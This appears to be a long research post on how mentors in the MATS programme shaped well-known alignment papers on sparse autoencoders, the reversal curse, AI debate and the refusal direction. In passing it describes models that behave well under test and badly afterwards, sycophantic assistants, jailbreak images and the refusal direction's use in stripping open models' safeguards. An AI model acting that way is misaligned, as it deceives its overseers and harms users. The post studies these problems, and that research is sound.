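When Conjecture published its interim report, an Anthropic researcher commented that Anthropic had been working on "very similar things", also with autoencoders. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic and Adam Shai each reproduced the results on artificial data. Anthropic published its own paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, weeks after Cunningham and colleagues published theirs. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. Cunningham, by then at Anthropic, was a coauthor.

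This reduces the credit for choosing the question if credit is measured by how much longer the field would otherwise have taken to find the answer. Sharkey estimated that the interim report sped up progress by 0.1 to 4 months. The paper itself may have sped it up by less, since Anthropic's paper followed so soon.

But the mentor effect depends on what the fellow would have done otherwise. Outsiders couldn't see most of Anthropic's work, but they could read Sharkey's post, which pointed them to a problem that a leading group was pursuing. An idea that saved the field only a few months could therefore still have made Cunningham's paper very influential rather than ordinary. The same argument applies to anyone else who read the post, so it shows the value of a well-chosen public question more than the value of being in Sharkey's stream.

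More than one group chose the question, which is also some evidence that it was a good one. But the choices weren't fully independent, because both groups were responding to Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition, and Bricken had commented on a draft of Conjecture's report. If the question was fairly obvious to people who had followed that work closely, a fellow needed only a mentor who knew the field well, and such mentors are more common than ones with exceptional judgement. Nanda's broad definition of taste includes knowing which problems are ripe, so Sharkey still gets some credit for taste, but not for the kind that would explain why a few mentors do much better than other competent ones.

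Anthropic's papers probably also brought the method much more attention, including citations for Cunningham and colleagues. Neither Sharkey nor the fellows controlled that.

Enthusiasm for the method has since declined. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda described sparse autoencoders as useful but overhyped. He said simpler tools were better at detecting a concept that researchers already had in mind, although teams using autoencoders had won a contest to find a model's hidden objective. Anthropic researchers, including Cunningham, introduced a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, in 2025. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes testing it on the small model GPT-2.

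## The reversal curse paper of 2023 and questions supplied by a mentor

Owain Evans had been studying what language models learn from their training text since at least 2021. The reversal curse paper grew out of that work, so compared with the sparse autoencoder paper, it is a more direct test of whether fellows succeed because a mentor gives them good questions.

### What the paper found

Most language models learn to predict each word from the words before it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that such a model often learns a fact in one order only. After training on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", it may fail to say who the first woman in space was.

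Their main experiment used invented people, because a model might already have read about real ones in either order. GPT-4 wrote names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington and the director of *A Journey Through Time*, and the researchers paired them at random. In 30 facts the name always came before the description, and in another 30 the description always came first. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could pick up the general pattern. With 30 paraphrases for each order, this made 3,600 short documents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, meaning they continued its training on this small set, and then tested it on questions in new wording. The largest version of GPT-3 answered correctly this often:

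| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Reproducing a whole description word for word is harder than reproducing a name, which partly explains the gap between 50% and 97%. Guessing at random among 30 names would score about 3%.

A score of zero could still hide a faint memory of the right answer, so the team also looked at probabilities. If n is the correct name, d the description and n′ another name from the training set, the reversal curse predicts that

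P(n | d) ≈ P(n′ | d)

or that the description makes the correct name no more likely than a wrong one. Across 12 training runs on four sizes of GPT-3, the team found no significant difference. In 11 of the 12, the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one.

"The Reversal Curse" also tested other training settings, a Llama model, and a larger set of 40,000 documents, and none of these helped. But GPT-3 reversed the statements almost perfectly when they appeared in the prompt. The failure therefore concerns how the model stores what it learned in training, not whether it understands that "A is B" implies "B is A".

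The test on real people is weaker evidence. The team asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when asked about her. The researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid identifying private people. They found the same imbalance in Llama models without that kind of training, which makes it a less likely explanation.

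### From truthfulness to "Taken out of context"

In 2021 Evans, his mentee Stephanie Lin, and Jacob Hilton published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions. The larger models did worse. The benchmark introduced a theme that runs through Evans's later work, that a model's training text can teach it things nobody intended.

By 2023 Evans was working on situational awareness. A model is situationally aware if it knows that it is a model and can tell whether people are testing it or using it in earnest. Such a model might behave well in a safety test and badly afterwards. Nobody knew how to measure situational awareness directly, so in *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) picked out one ability that it would probably require. They called it out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts from training that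 the prompt doesn't mention. David Krueger, whom Evans mentored in 2016, had helped introduce the term "out-of-context" in earlier work with Dmitrii Krasheninnikov.

The researchers trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", and then asked them to reply as Pangolin without mentioning German. Across seven such tasks, GPT-3 scored 2% before training, at most 6% after training on a single repeated description of each chatbot, and 17% after training on paraphrases of each description. In another experiment, the researchers secretly rewarded a model for replying in German. The model found the hidden reward if it had been trained on descriptions of Pangolin, but never without that training.

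The reversal effect appears in this paper's list of limitations. A model trained on a sentence naming the mayor of an invented town didn't produce the mayor's name when asked who the mayor was. The authors called this the "Curse of Reversal" and cited a manuscript in preparation. That manuscript and this paper both came out in September 2023. The paper on the side finding has since drawn nearly four times as many citations as the paper on the original question.

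### Who did what

Both papers thank MATS for support throughout the project, but neither acknowledgement gives a cohort. MATS lists both under summer 2023, with the same four fellows on each. The papers' contribution statements show in some detail who did what.

| Author | MATS fellow | *Taken out of context* | *The Reversal Curse* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukas Berglund | Yes | Experiments that went unpublished or into the other paper | Designed and ran the invented-facts and celebrity experiments, helped write |
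| Asa Cooper Stickland | Yes | Ran the test that required combining two facts, helped write | Discovered the effect with Balesni |
| Meg Tong | Yes | Designed the chatbot tests and ran the main ones | Ran an unpublished variant of the celebrity test |
| Max Kaufmann | Yes | Unpublished experiments, helped write | Helped with figures and feedback |
| Mikita Balesni | Not listed | Designed and ran a test of whether models trust reliable sources | Discovered the effect with Cooper Stickland |
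| Tomasz Korbak | Not listed | Designed and ran the hidden-reward experiment | Helped with figures and feedback |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | No | Key concepts, co-managed the first half | Not an author |
| Owain Evans | Mentor | Key concepts, main writer, managed the project | Helped write, managed the project |

Evans and Kokotajlo, who was then at OpenAI, therefore supplied the broad question of what models can work out from their training documents. Neither seems to have supplied the narrower question about reversal. Balesni and Cooper Stickland discovered the effect while working on the chatbot paper, and Berglund designed the experiments that established it. Of the two discoverers, only Cooper Stickland was a MATS fellow. Balesni was affiliated with Apollo Research, though Evans counts him among his 2023 mentees. It isn't clear from the statements who decided that the effect deserved its own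 paper, which may have been the most valuable decision in the project. As the manager, Evans must at least have agreed to it.

The research may well have started before the summer programme did, in which case some of the fellows had more than twelve weeks with Evans. The team took its list of celebrities from the film database IMDb on 28 June 2023, so it knew about the effect by early summer. Cooper Stickland had also been in MATS's previous cohort, and Kokotajlo managed only the first half of the chatbot project.

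There's no good record of how often Evans gave feedback, but the experiments produced results quickly, so a fellow could learn whether an idea worked without waiting for a weekly meeting. In the August 2024 interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans credited much of his progress to fine-tuning models through OpenAI's public interface, which is cheap and allows many attempts. Berglund and colleagues put the cost of using the interface for the invented-facts and celebrity experiments at about $100 each. Before releasing the reversal paper, Evans asked someone at a leading AI company how much it might speed up the development of more capable models.

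The team left out much of its work, including Kaufmann's experiments, some of Berglund's, and Tong's variant of the celebrity test. They also set aside an attempt to combine the chatbot tasks with unreliable sources because the early results were inconclusive. It is unclear whether Evans or the fellows made these choices, so these decisions are poor evidence of a mentor's skill at dropping weak ideas.

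The papers give only the fellows' affiliations, so their earlier records are hard to judge. Berglund was at Vanderbilt University, Cooper Stickland was at New York University and Tong was independent. Several of the group later joined Anthropic or government AI safety institutes, but a well-known paper would have helped them get those jobs, so it is impossible to tell from their later careers how strong they were beforehand. A selection effect is still possible, but there is less evidence for or against it than in Cunningham's case.

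### Why a standing list of questions might work

Evans's list of research questions is public. According to MATS's *AI Evaluations*, his stream studies how to define and measure situational awareness, how to predict the emergence of other dangerous capabilities, and honesty and introspection in language models. He has mentored over 35 researchers on these and earlier topics.

The way he builds the list probably matters as much as the topics. In the 2024 interview he said he looks for areas that need both conceptual work and experiments, often ideas that people in AI safety have discussed but nobody has defined well enough to measure. He trained in analytic philosophy and has run experiments on human cognition. He also sets aside time to think with pen and paper, without reading or running experiments. The definition of situational awareness in the chatbot paper fits this approach, since it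 borrows the idea of self-locating knowledge from philosophy. For example, if Brad Pitt had amnesia, he could read all about Brad Pitt without knowing that he is Brad Pitt.

The fellows then receive problems small enough to finish. The reversal test needed only 90 invented facts, and the team tested the model on 60 of them, with ten prompts each. The test gave a clear answer because a model either produces the name or doesn't. A fellow with little experience could design and run a test like that, and a mentor could check it in an hour.

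The strongest version of the argument also holds that the answers to such questions are surprising either way. This was true of the chatbot tests, where the researchers were surprised that the models succeeded at all, and a clear failure would have suggested that a worrying ability was still some way off. It was not really true of reversal, because few people would have thought the result worth a paper if GPT-3 had answered in both directions. That question was worth asking mainly because it took so little work to test. Evans does check for surprise when he can. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes long interviews, that his team had asked people to predict the result of the later emergent misalignment experiments before showing it to them.

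Another fellow's project from the same summer makes it hard to credit the list of questions alone. Alexander Meinke worked with Evans on whether abstract statements in training data change a model's predictions, for example whether a model trained on statements that the climate will warm forecasts higher temperatures. The statements did change predictions, but the effect was small and grew surprisingly little with the size of the model. MATS listed 11 citations for the paper in August 2026. Meinke had the same mentor, the same agenda and much the same methods as the reversal team. The most visible difference was the size of the effect, which neither he nor Evans could choose.

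The line of work continued after 2023, and two later papers by Evans's mentees are its best-known successors:

- Johannes Treutlein led "Connecting the Dots" (2024), in which a model trained on single coin flips could say whether the coin was biased.
- Jan Betley is the first author of "Tell Me About Yourself" (2025) and probably led it; models trained to make risky financial choices went on to describe themselves as risk-loving.

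Evans lists both men as mentees for 2024 without naming their programme. The papers address the same kind of question as the chatbot paper, with stronger models, as one would expect if the mentor carried the agenda from one group to the next. Other researchers have since looked for simpler explanations. Wang, Engels and colleagues, in a MATS paper co-written with Neel Nanda, found that in many of these experiments the extra training mostly adds one fixed direction to the model's activity, which pushes it towards a general concept. This finding makes the results less mysterious, although the models still behaved as reported.

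### Others who found the same asymmetry

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, describes two other groups as co-discoverers of the reversal curse. In August 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published a study that estimated how much each training example influences a model's output. Examples with A before B had a large influence when the model had to produce B after A, but examples in the opposite order had very little. A few days after the reversal curse paper came out, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li reported that models they had trained from scratch on synthetic data also failed completely in the reverse direction. Earlier research on editing facts inside models had also found signs that models store associations in one direction.

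So the field would have learned about the effect at about the same time without Evans or his fellows, which counts against the idea that the discovery needed unusual judgement. The groups had some contact, since Grosse commented on the reversal curse paper, but Allen-Zhu and Li reached the same result with a different method.

A defender of taste can reply that finding an effect is only part of the work. Grosse and colleagues reported the asymmetry in a study of a general method, using approximations and private models. Berglund and colleagues gave the effect a definition, a test that anyone could repeat for about $100, and an example about Tom Cruise that a reader could try on ChatGPT in a minute. Other researchers quickly took up their version. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) appeared within about two months and traced part of the problem to the training objective.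 GLM, which has a different objective, got about 80% on one of the reversed tasks where Llama got 0%. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reused Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. Allen-Zhu himself adopted the name in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which reduced the problem by training models on text in both directions.

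The reply is persuasive about why this paper became the standard reference, but it is less clear that the research taste behind it was the mentor's. Evans was the main writer of the chatbot paper, where the name first appeared, and he helped write the reversal paper, so the framing may owe a lot to him. But Berglund, a fellow, designed the two experiments that made the claim precise.

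## The debate paper of 2024 and fast feedback from a mentor

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, has published the working rules he gives the people he supervises, so his projects are more informative about feedback than Evans's. The best known of these projects led to a paper that won a best paper award at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. The paper tests debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two of the paper's ten authors were MATS fellows.

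### The experiment

Developers often train language models on human ratings of their answers. This stops working when people can't tell which answer is right. In a debate, two strong models argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks one. Researchers hope that a wrong answer is harder to defend than a right one when an opponent is looking for flaws.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judges couldn't. In each of three rounds, each debater could write up to 150 words, respond to the other's earlier arguments and quote the story. A tool marked the quotes that matched the text exactly, and the researchers told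 the judges to trust only those.

They compared debate with judges who had no help and with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge can ask it questions. GPT-4 Turbo was both the debater and the model judge in these results:

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
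| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | 92.5% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

Debate raised the model judge's accuracy from 48% with no help to 76%, which closed about 63% of the gap to the 92.5% it reached with the story. Consultancy closed about 13%. The human figures come from 21 judges, whom the team selected from 30 for agreeing with each other and explaining their choices well. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

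The title refers to a second result, that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. The team strengthened the debaters by having a model write several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model, which also couldn't see the story, found most convincing. To measure persuasiveness, they ran a tournament between 20 debaters and rated them as chess players are rated, so that a debater 100 points ahead of its opponent should win about 64% of the time. Judges became more accurate as ratings rose because extra persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants misled the judge more often. A supervisor who doesn't know the right answer can still measure who wins debates, so training models to win might also make their judges more accurate.

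The judges lacked only information, but a future system might also reason better than its judge, and a debate might not help then. Accuracy also fell without the quote tool. Soon after publication, a reader objected that the abstract made the result sound too general. Valentine, one of the fellows, agreed that it needed a caveat and confirmed that the team had tested the link between persuasiveness and accuracy only on this set of questions. The final abstract names the reading task.

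Later work has not removed that limit. Anthony Fleming repeated the experiment on a small scale for a course, without optimising the debaters for persuasiveness, and found that debate still helped, but he used the same kind of reading task. Obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find, would be a harder test. Irving, one of the researchers who first proposed debate, has written that follow-up experiments on supervising stronger systems, including those on debate, were too underpowered to detect this problem. He hopes to see more experiments with human participants and datasets built to provoke the problem. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, made supervising stronger systems its first focus and is studying debate through theory and experiments.

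### The fellows and the source of the idea

The two fellows, John Hughes and Dan Valentine, were in the summer 2023 cohort, where MATS lists the paper. That cohort had eight weeks of research in Berkeley and a four-month extension. Much of the work must have happened after the first eight weeks, because the human trial alone took nine weeks and OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo only in November 2023. Khan and colleagues posted the paper on 9 February 2024, months before the summer 2024 cohort began. MATS also credits the 2024 cohort with "contributions" to it, probably because the award came that summer. Valentine appears in that cohort too, as a fellow on a different paper. A count of breakout results by cohort should include the debate paper once, under 2023.

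Akbir Khan, then a doctoral student at University College London, led the project and took part in every component. Of the two fellows, Hughes ran the experiments with model judges and Valentine ran the human trial, though all three are equal first authors. MATS paid Hughes and Valentine for part of the project.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, and several of the 2024 paper's senior authors had worked on it since. Perez led a 2019 study in which models argued by selecting sentences from a text. He and Samuel Bowman, another adviser on the 2024 paper, co-wrote a 2022 study in which a single turn of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions.

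Bowman and others at New York University then introduced the hidden story and the consultancy baseline. Julian Michael recalls in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that they hired half of the university's debate team, and that debates between these debaters beat consultancy. They found no benefit when language models debated. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman said his and his collaborators' main agenda was debate between AI systems with a human judge. Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic, also an author of the 2024 paper, was running a parallel project in which he trained the debaters.

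The fellows took up a question their supervisors were already working on, though Khan may also have brought it with him. He thanks three researchers for conversations that shaped his thinking over several years, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Akbir Khan* records a $55,000 grant to him, dated 1 October 2023, for computing on debate.

### How Perez runs a project

Three weeks after the debate paper appeared, Perez (2024) set out his default rules for projects outside Anthropic, including those with MATS fellows, in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*. The debate project probably followed similar rules, although he doesn't describe it.

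Each project has its own Slack channel. After every full day of work, a fellow posts what she did, what she plans to do next and what is slowing her down. At a weekly meeting, fellows show slides of their results and propose a ranked list of next steps. Perez thinks it is easier for a supervisor to rank options than to invent them, because the fellow knows the experiments better. Fellows also book a private conversation with him at least every four weeks.

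Between meetings, he tries to get as much information as possible from each hour of work. He recommends trying an idea in this order, skipping a step only for a very strong reason:

1. Send 10 to 100 messages to various models in a chat window, and improve the prompt after each mistake.
2. Put examples of good answers in the prompt.
3. Generate many answers and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest.
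4. Continue the model's training on labelled examples.
5. Use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs and takes more time, computing and code.

The quick tests come first because they can provide more information per hour. If an idea has an even chance of working, and an hour of chatting with a model gives the right verdict 80% of the time, that hour provides 0.28 of the one bit needed to settle the question. A 40-hour training run that settles it provides 0.025 bits an hour, about a tenth as much. The main debate results stop at step three. Valentine has defended this choice, arguing that picking the best of many arguments is a reasonable approximation of a moderate amount of reinforcement learning.

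Perez also asks fellows to limit the experiments they run frequently to under about 16 hours. A fellow can then start one in the evening, read the results in the morning and write the next one during the day. To shorten a run, he suggests using a smaller model or testing on 300 to 1,000 examples instead of a full dataset.

He steps in mostly at the start and when something is going wrong. With inexperienced fellows, he usually sets the direction himself and judges them mainly on execution. When he assesses collaborators, getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70% and directing the project for 20%. He reads the daily updates to see whether someone is stuck or doing unnecessary work, but warns that he may take one to seven days to reply. Fellows can book extra meetings at any time, though one of his Astra fellows commented on the post that they routinely book too few.

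### What daily feedback changes

Daily feedback gives a mentor more chances to correct a project. A fellow who decides each morning what to do makes 50 decisions in ten five-day weeks. If her mentor gives feedback only on Friday afternoons, he can correct only ten of those decisions before she builds on them. With feedback every evening, he can correct all 50.

Suppose one decision in five is bad, for example because the experiment can't distinguish between two explanations, and that all work is wasted from then until the mentor points out the mistake. Under weekly feedback, Monday is useful with probability 0.8, Tuesday with probability 0.8², and so on, which gives

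10 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵) ≈ 27 useful days.

With daily feedback, each day has a 0.8 probability of being useful, which gives 40 expected useful days. The 13 extra days amount to more than two and a half weeks of a ten-week project.

The gain is smaller for fellows who catch their own mistakes. If a fellow notices half of her mistakes herself by the end of each day, weekly feedback gives about 36 useful days and daily feedback gives 40. Fast feedback should therefore help inexperienced fellows most and be less useful to mentors who attract very strong fellows. The calculation also assumes that the mentor is always right and answers every evening. Perez asks for daily reports but doesn't promise daily answers, so his fellows probably get something between weekly and daily feedback, depending on how often they ask for help. Neel Nanda's research sprints instead shorten the loop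 by limiting how long a project can run before a review.

### Whose judgement mattered

The most valuable decision may have been to abandon the project's first version. Valentine wrote that the team originally gave the debaters and the judge the same information, hoping that a debate would improve the judge's answers to questions it could already attempt. They tried several datasets for a few weeks without success. Models weaker than GPT-4 were poor judges. When the judge already did well, the transcript mostly added noise, and when it did badly, the debaters weren't good enough to make valid arguments. The team then switched to the hidden stories and got their result there.

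Fast feedback should achieve this, since a few weeks is a small part of a project that lasted more than half a year. But it isn't clear who proposed the move. Perez could have seen the failures in the daily updates, Bowman knew the hidden-story setting from his own group's study, and Khan was leading the work. It is also unclear who deserves credit for the decisive observation that persuasion makes judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. Hughes ran the experiments behind it, but designing a comparison that could show both effects mattered at least as much.

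The contributions section names six advisers and credits Perez with "a tremendous amount of experimental ideas". This is the most direct evidence so far of a mentor's influence after a project had begun, and it fits his account of how he supervises. But such an experienced group could probably have come up with many ideas without him. Khan's doctoral advisers, Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette, were also on the paper, so even the lead author's progress can't be credited to one supervisor.

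Timing also helped. Debate worked well with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, only slightly with Claude 2.1, and had no clear effect with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, a few months before the fellows started. A team with the same mentor and habits would probably have found nothing a year earlier, much as Perez and Bowman did in 2022.

Perez may have selected fellows who were already good at what his method requires. Speed of implementation alone makes up 45% of what he looks for. Hughes was also affiliated with Speechmatics, a speech recognition company, and Valentine has mentioned working at several software companies.

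Perez's account can't settle this, because it describes what he believes works and doesn't compare his fellows with others who worked differently. His other papers are slightly more informative. The 2023 sycophancy paper showed that several commercial assistants tended to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and that the human ratings used to train such models partly encourage this.

Both papers were widely cited, but other projects of his were not. Valentine, Hughes and Perez worked together again on a paper about images designed to make models ignore their safety training, listed under MATS's summer 2024 cohort. They tested more than 40 models and found that an image that worked on one model rarely worked on another. MATS reported 20 citations for that paper in December 2025, compared with 244 for the debate paper in August 2026. The image paper had less time to collect citations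 and reported a mostly negative result. Still, the three presumably kept the same working habits, so fast feedback doesn't seem to be enough to produce a breakout result.

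## The refusal direction paper of 2024 and the dropping of weak projects

Neel Nanda also wants his fellows to learn quickly whether an idea works, but he puts more emphasis than Perez on dropping the ones that don't. The best-known paper from his stream came out of a stalled project. His fellows wanted to map how a language model refuses harmful requests, learned little from the map, and published a simpler finding instead.

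### What the paper found

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that this behaviour depends largely on one direction in a model's activations ("direction" has the same meaning as in the sparse autoencoder paper). Changing that direction changed whether the model refused. They found this in 13 popular open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

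The team made no claim about what the direction represents. It might stand for refusal, for harm or danger, or for something people have no name for. They also couldn't explain how a model gets from the words of a request to the direction, or from the direction to the words of a refusal.

Later evidence mostly supports the finding but suggests that one direction doesn't always fully explain refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) covers eight newer models. Each model's own direction affected refusal and accounted for between 41% and 92% of the rise in refusals that some added text caused. Random directions had almost no effect. In *Refusal Representation in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct*, a small replication that was not peer-reviewed, no single direction was enough to explain refusal in that one-billion-parameter model.

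### From a circuit to a direction

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began studying refusal in a different mentoring programme, Berkeley's Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). Former MATS fellow Nina Panickssery, then writing as Nina Rimsky, mentored them there.

Their first results came from one model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. In *Refusal mechanisms*, which Arditi posted on 8 December 2023, they compared the model's activity on 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests phrased the same way, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a pie. They found six attention heads, components that move information between words, that were enough to make the model refuse harmless requests. The altered model refused to explain how to make a teddy bear, on the grounds that creating a living being takes expertise and love.

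Arditi and Obeso hoped to work out the full refusal circuit, the set of components that together produce the behaviour. This already looked hard, because when a commenter asked whether the same six heads could also reduce refusals, Arditi replied that two such experiments had failed, so the model probably had other routes to refusal. The post also described a "refusal direction", calculated from the six heads, which could increase or reduce refusals. It therefore contained the central idea of the final paper in December, though only for one model and a narrow set of requests.

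Applications for Nanda's winter 2023–24 stream had closed four weeks earlier, on 10 November, according to MATS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Hub*. Arditi and Obeso continued the refusal project in that stream, still looking for the circuit. They found its rough outline with the field's standard methods but struggled to learn much from it. They then stopped studying individual components and looked for a single feature shared by many different harmful requests.

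They announced the result on 27 April 2024 in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview of the paper. In a footnote, they suggested that the circuit had been a poor target because models do not learn to refuse until the last stage of training, which seems to adjust existing machinery rather than build new circuits. The full paper followed on 17 June, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted it for its main track that year.

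### What Nanda and Gurnee contributed

According to the contribution statement in the preview post, Arditi discovered and confirmed that one direction was enough. He and Obeso ran all the experiments in the post, and Arditi wrote most of the text. Aaquib Syed ran some of the initial experiments. Nanda and his co-supervisor Wes Gurnee, another interpretability researcher, gave guidance and feedback throughout and edited the post.

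In a later comment under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Nanda described the finding as a fallback idea that Arditi had come up with from partial results of the circuit work. Nanda already took it as standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to a single direction, so he didn't think the paper was a big deal. "I was wrong!" he wrote. The paper became his most cited MATS paper, with more than 400 citations, which would place it at least fifth in the earlier table of papers from two cohorts. For a while it was also a common answer when he asked people what had drawn them into interpretability.

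Nanda's admission that he underrated his fellows' best result is more credible than the usual praise between mentors and fellows, because he gains nothing by saying it. It also counts against the claim that a mentor's taste explains breakout results. His knowledge of the field may even have hidden the paper's value from him, because experts already knew the pattern it showed, while most readers had never seen it demonstrated so clearly. Nanda now thinks the paper succeeded because it had a compelling application and gave a short, hard-to-fake example of interpretability working on real models.

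The team knew that people could use the finding to weaken the safeguards of open models. Nanda thought publishing was clearly fine, because cheap retraining could already do this and he assumed anyone who cared would use it. He also misjudged the demand for the new method, which many people turned out to want. He still believes that modified models would have spread either way, and that the paper's influence on research matters more.

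The supervisors may deserve more credit than the statement gives them. Nanda regarded single directions as standard wisdom, so a team he met regularly would probably have considered one when the circuit work stalled. The finding was also extended from one model in December to 13 in June, and experienced supervisors typically ask for wider tests. But nobody has recorded who suggested either step, and Nanda credits Arditi with the idea.

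Earlier researchers had also come close to this result. The representation engineering paper, which Hendrycks supervised, identified a direction for harmfulness in one model and used it to raise refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points. Panickssery and her co-authors found a refusal direction that changed a model's multiple-choice answers but not its open-ended answers. Arditi and his co-authors added a section on this work the day after the preview appeared, after a discussion in the comments. Nanda says he often meets people who wrongly believe that the refusal direction paper introduced steering vectors, and that it accidentally received some of the credit for the broader finding.

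The answers to the five questions mostly favour the fellows:

1. Arditi and Obeso brought the question with them. They may have got it from Panickssery, or from public discussion, since their first post mentions recent interest in refusal as a subject for interpretability. Nanda didn't supply it.
2. Arditi made the decisive observation.
3. Feedback came throughout the project from two supervisors. How often they met that winter isn't clear. In recent cohorts Nanda has met each pair for an hour and a half a week.
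4. The team dropped the circuit, which had been the purpose of the project.
5. Both fellows had already produced a public result on the same subject, under a different mentor.

The last answer makes a selection effect plausible. Arditi's later work, including Anthropic's 2025 research on persona vectors, also suggests that he was an unusually strong fellow, though this paper must have helped his career.

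Of the cases so far, this comes closest to a breakout result that fellows conceived and steered themselves. It doesn't show that they could have done it alone, because they had a mentor at every stage.

### How Nanda's stream chooses fellows and projects

Nanda's selection takes longer than most mentors'. Applicants first spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. In autumn 2025 he planned to admit about 32 applicants to a paid five-week online phase. They spend the first three weeks part-time on reading, talks and projects lasting a few days, and the last two working full-time in pairs on the sprint. About eight people then move on to the 12-week research phase, where each pair writes a paper.

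*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) again listed about 32 places in the online phase, from 2 February to 6 March 2026, and about eight in the research phase, from 1 June to 21 August. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the whole summer cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so Nanda took about 7% of the fellows. That alone gives him more chances of a breakout result than most mentors have.

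Nanda recommends a similar pattern to people learning interpretability on their own. After a few weeks of very small projects, they should work in sprints of one to two weeks, review each sprint when it ends, and switch projects unless the current one is going very well. Eventually they should commit to one project for longer. He published this advice for newcomers in 2025, so it doesn't show that he applied the same rule to Arditi and Obeso.

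### Why ending projects early can help

A made-up example shows how much the rule could matter. A fellow has ten weeks. One in five ideas is good, meaning it will give a strong result after six weeks of work, and the rest will never give one. If she picks one idea and stays with it, she has a 20% chance of a strong result, and the four spare weeks don't help.

Suppose instead that she reviews each project after two weeks. At the review she recognises a good idea 80% of the time, and she always recognises a poor one. She can start a new project at the beginning of weeks 1, 3 and 5, and still have six weeks for the third. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so her chance of at least one strong result is

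1 − (1 − 0.16)³ ≈ 0.41

This is about twice her chance with a single project, even though she throws away one good idea in five.

Her judgement at the review makes a large difference. In the last row below, one in four poor ideas also passes the review, and she spends the rest of her ten weeks on it.

| How she works | Chance of a strong result |
|---|---|
| One project for all ten weeks | 20% |
| Reviews every two weeks, recognises half of the good ideas | 27% |
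| Reviews every two weeks, recognises 80% of the good ideas | 41% |
| The same, but a quarter of the poor ideas also pass | 33% |

A mentor could help a great deal here without proposing any ideas. If he helps the fellow recognise 80% of good ideas instead of half, he raises her chance from 27% to 41%, and he only needs to attend two or three reviews. This fits Nanda's view that taste takes years to acquire but little time to use. A mentor is also less attached to the project than the fellow, who may have spent two weeks on it and told her friends about it.

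### What the rule costs

The arithmetic depends on good ideas looking good after two weeks, and some don't. If the fellow recognises fewer than about 36% of good ideas at the review, she would do better to choose an idea at random and stay with it. The rule also favours ideas that show results quickly over those that need a month of preparation, such as building a dataset or running a trial with human participants like the one in the debate paper.

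A strict version of the rule might have ended the refusal project and sent Arditi and Obeso to another subject, because their circuit work wasn't going very well. But the single direction came from partial results of that work. They dropped the approach and kept the question, much as the debate team did when it moved to hidden stories. The invented example leaves this option out because it assumes that nothing carries over from a failed project. In practice, a good mentor has to judge which part of a project has failed, which is harder than deciding whether to continue.

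It is also hard to tell how much of the stream's success comes from dropping weak projects, because the sprint selects fellows at the same time. Suppose all 16 pairs in the online phase are equally able, and each has a one-in-five chance of finding a promising project during the sprint. If Nanda takes the four pairs with the best projects, about three of the four will usually have a promising one, compared with fewer than one on average if he chose four pairs at random. If the pairs continue with those projects, Nanda's stream starts the research phase well ahead of other streams, before he has supervised any of it.

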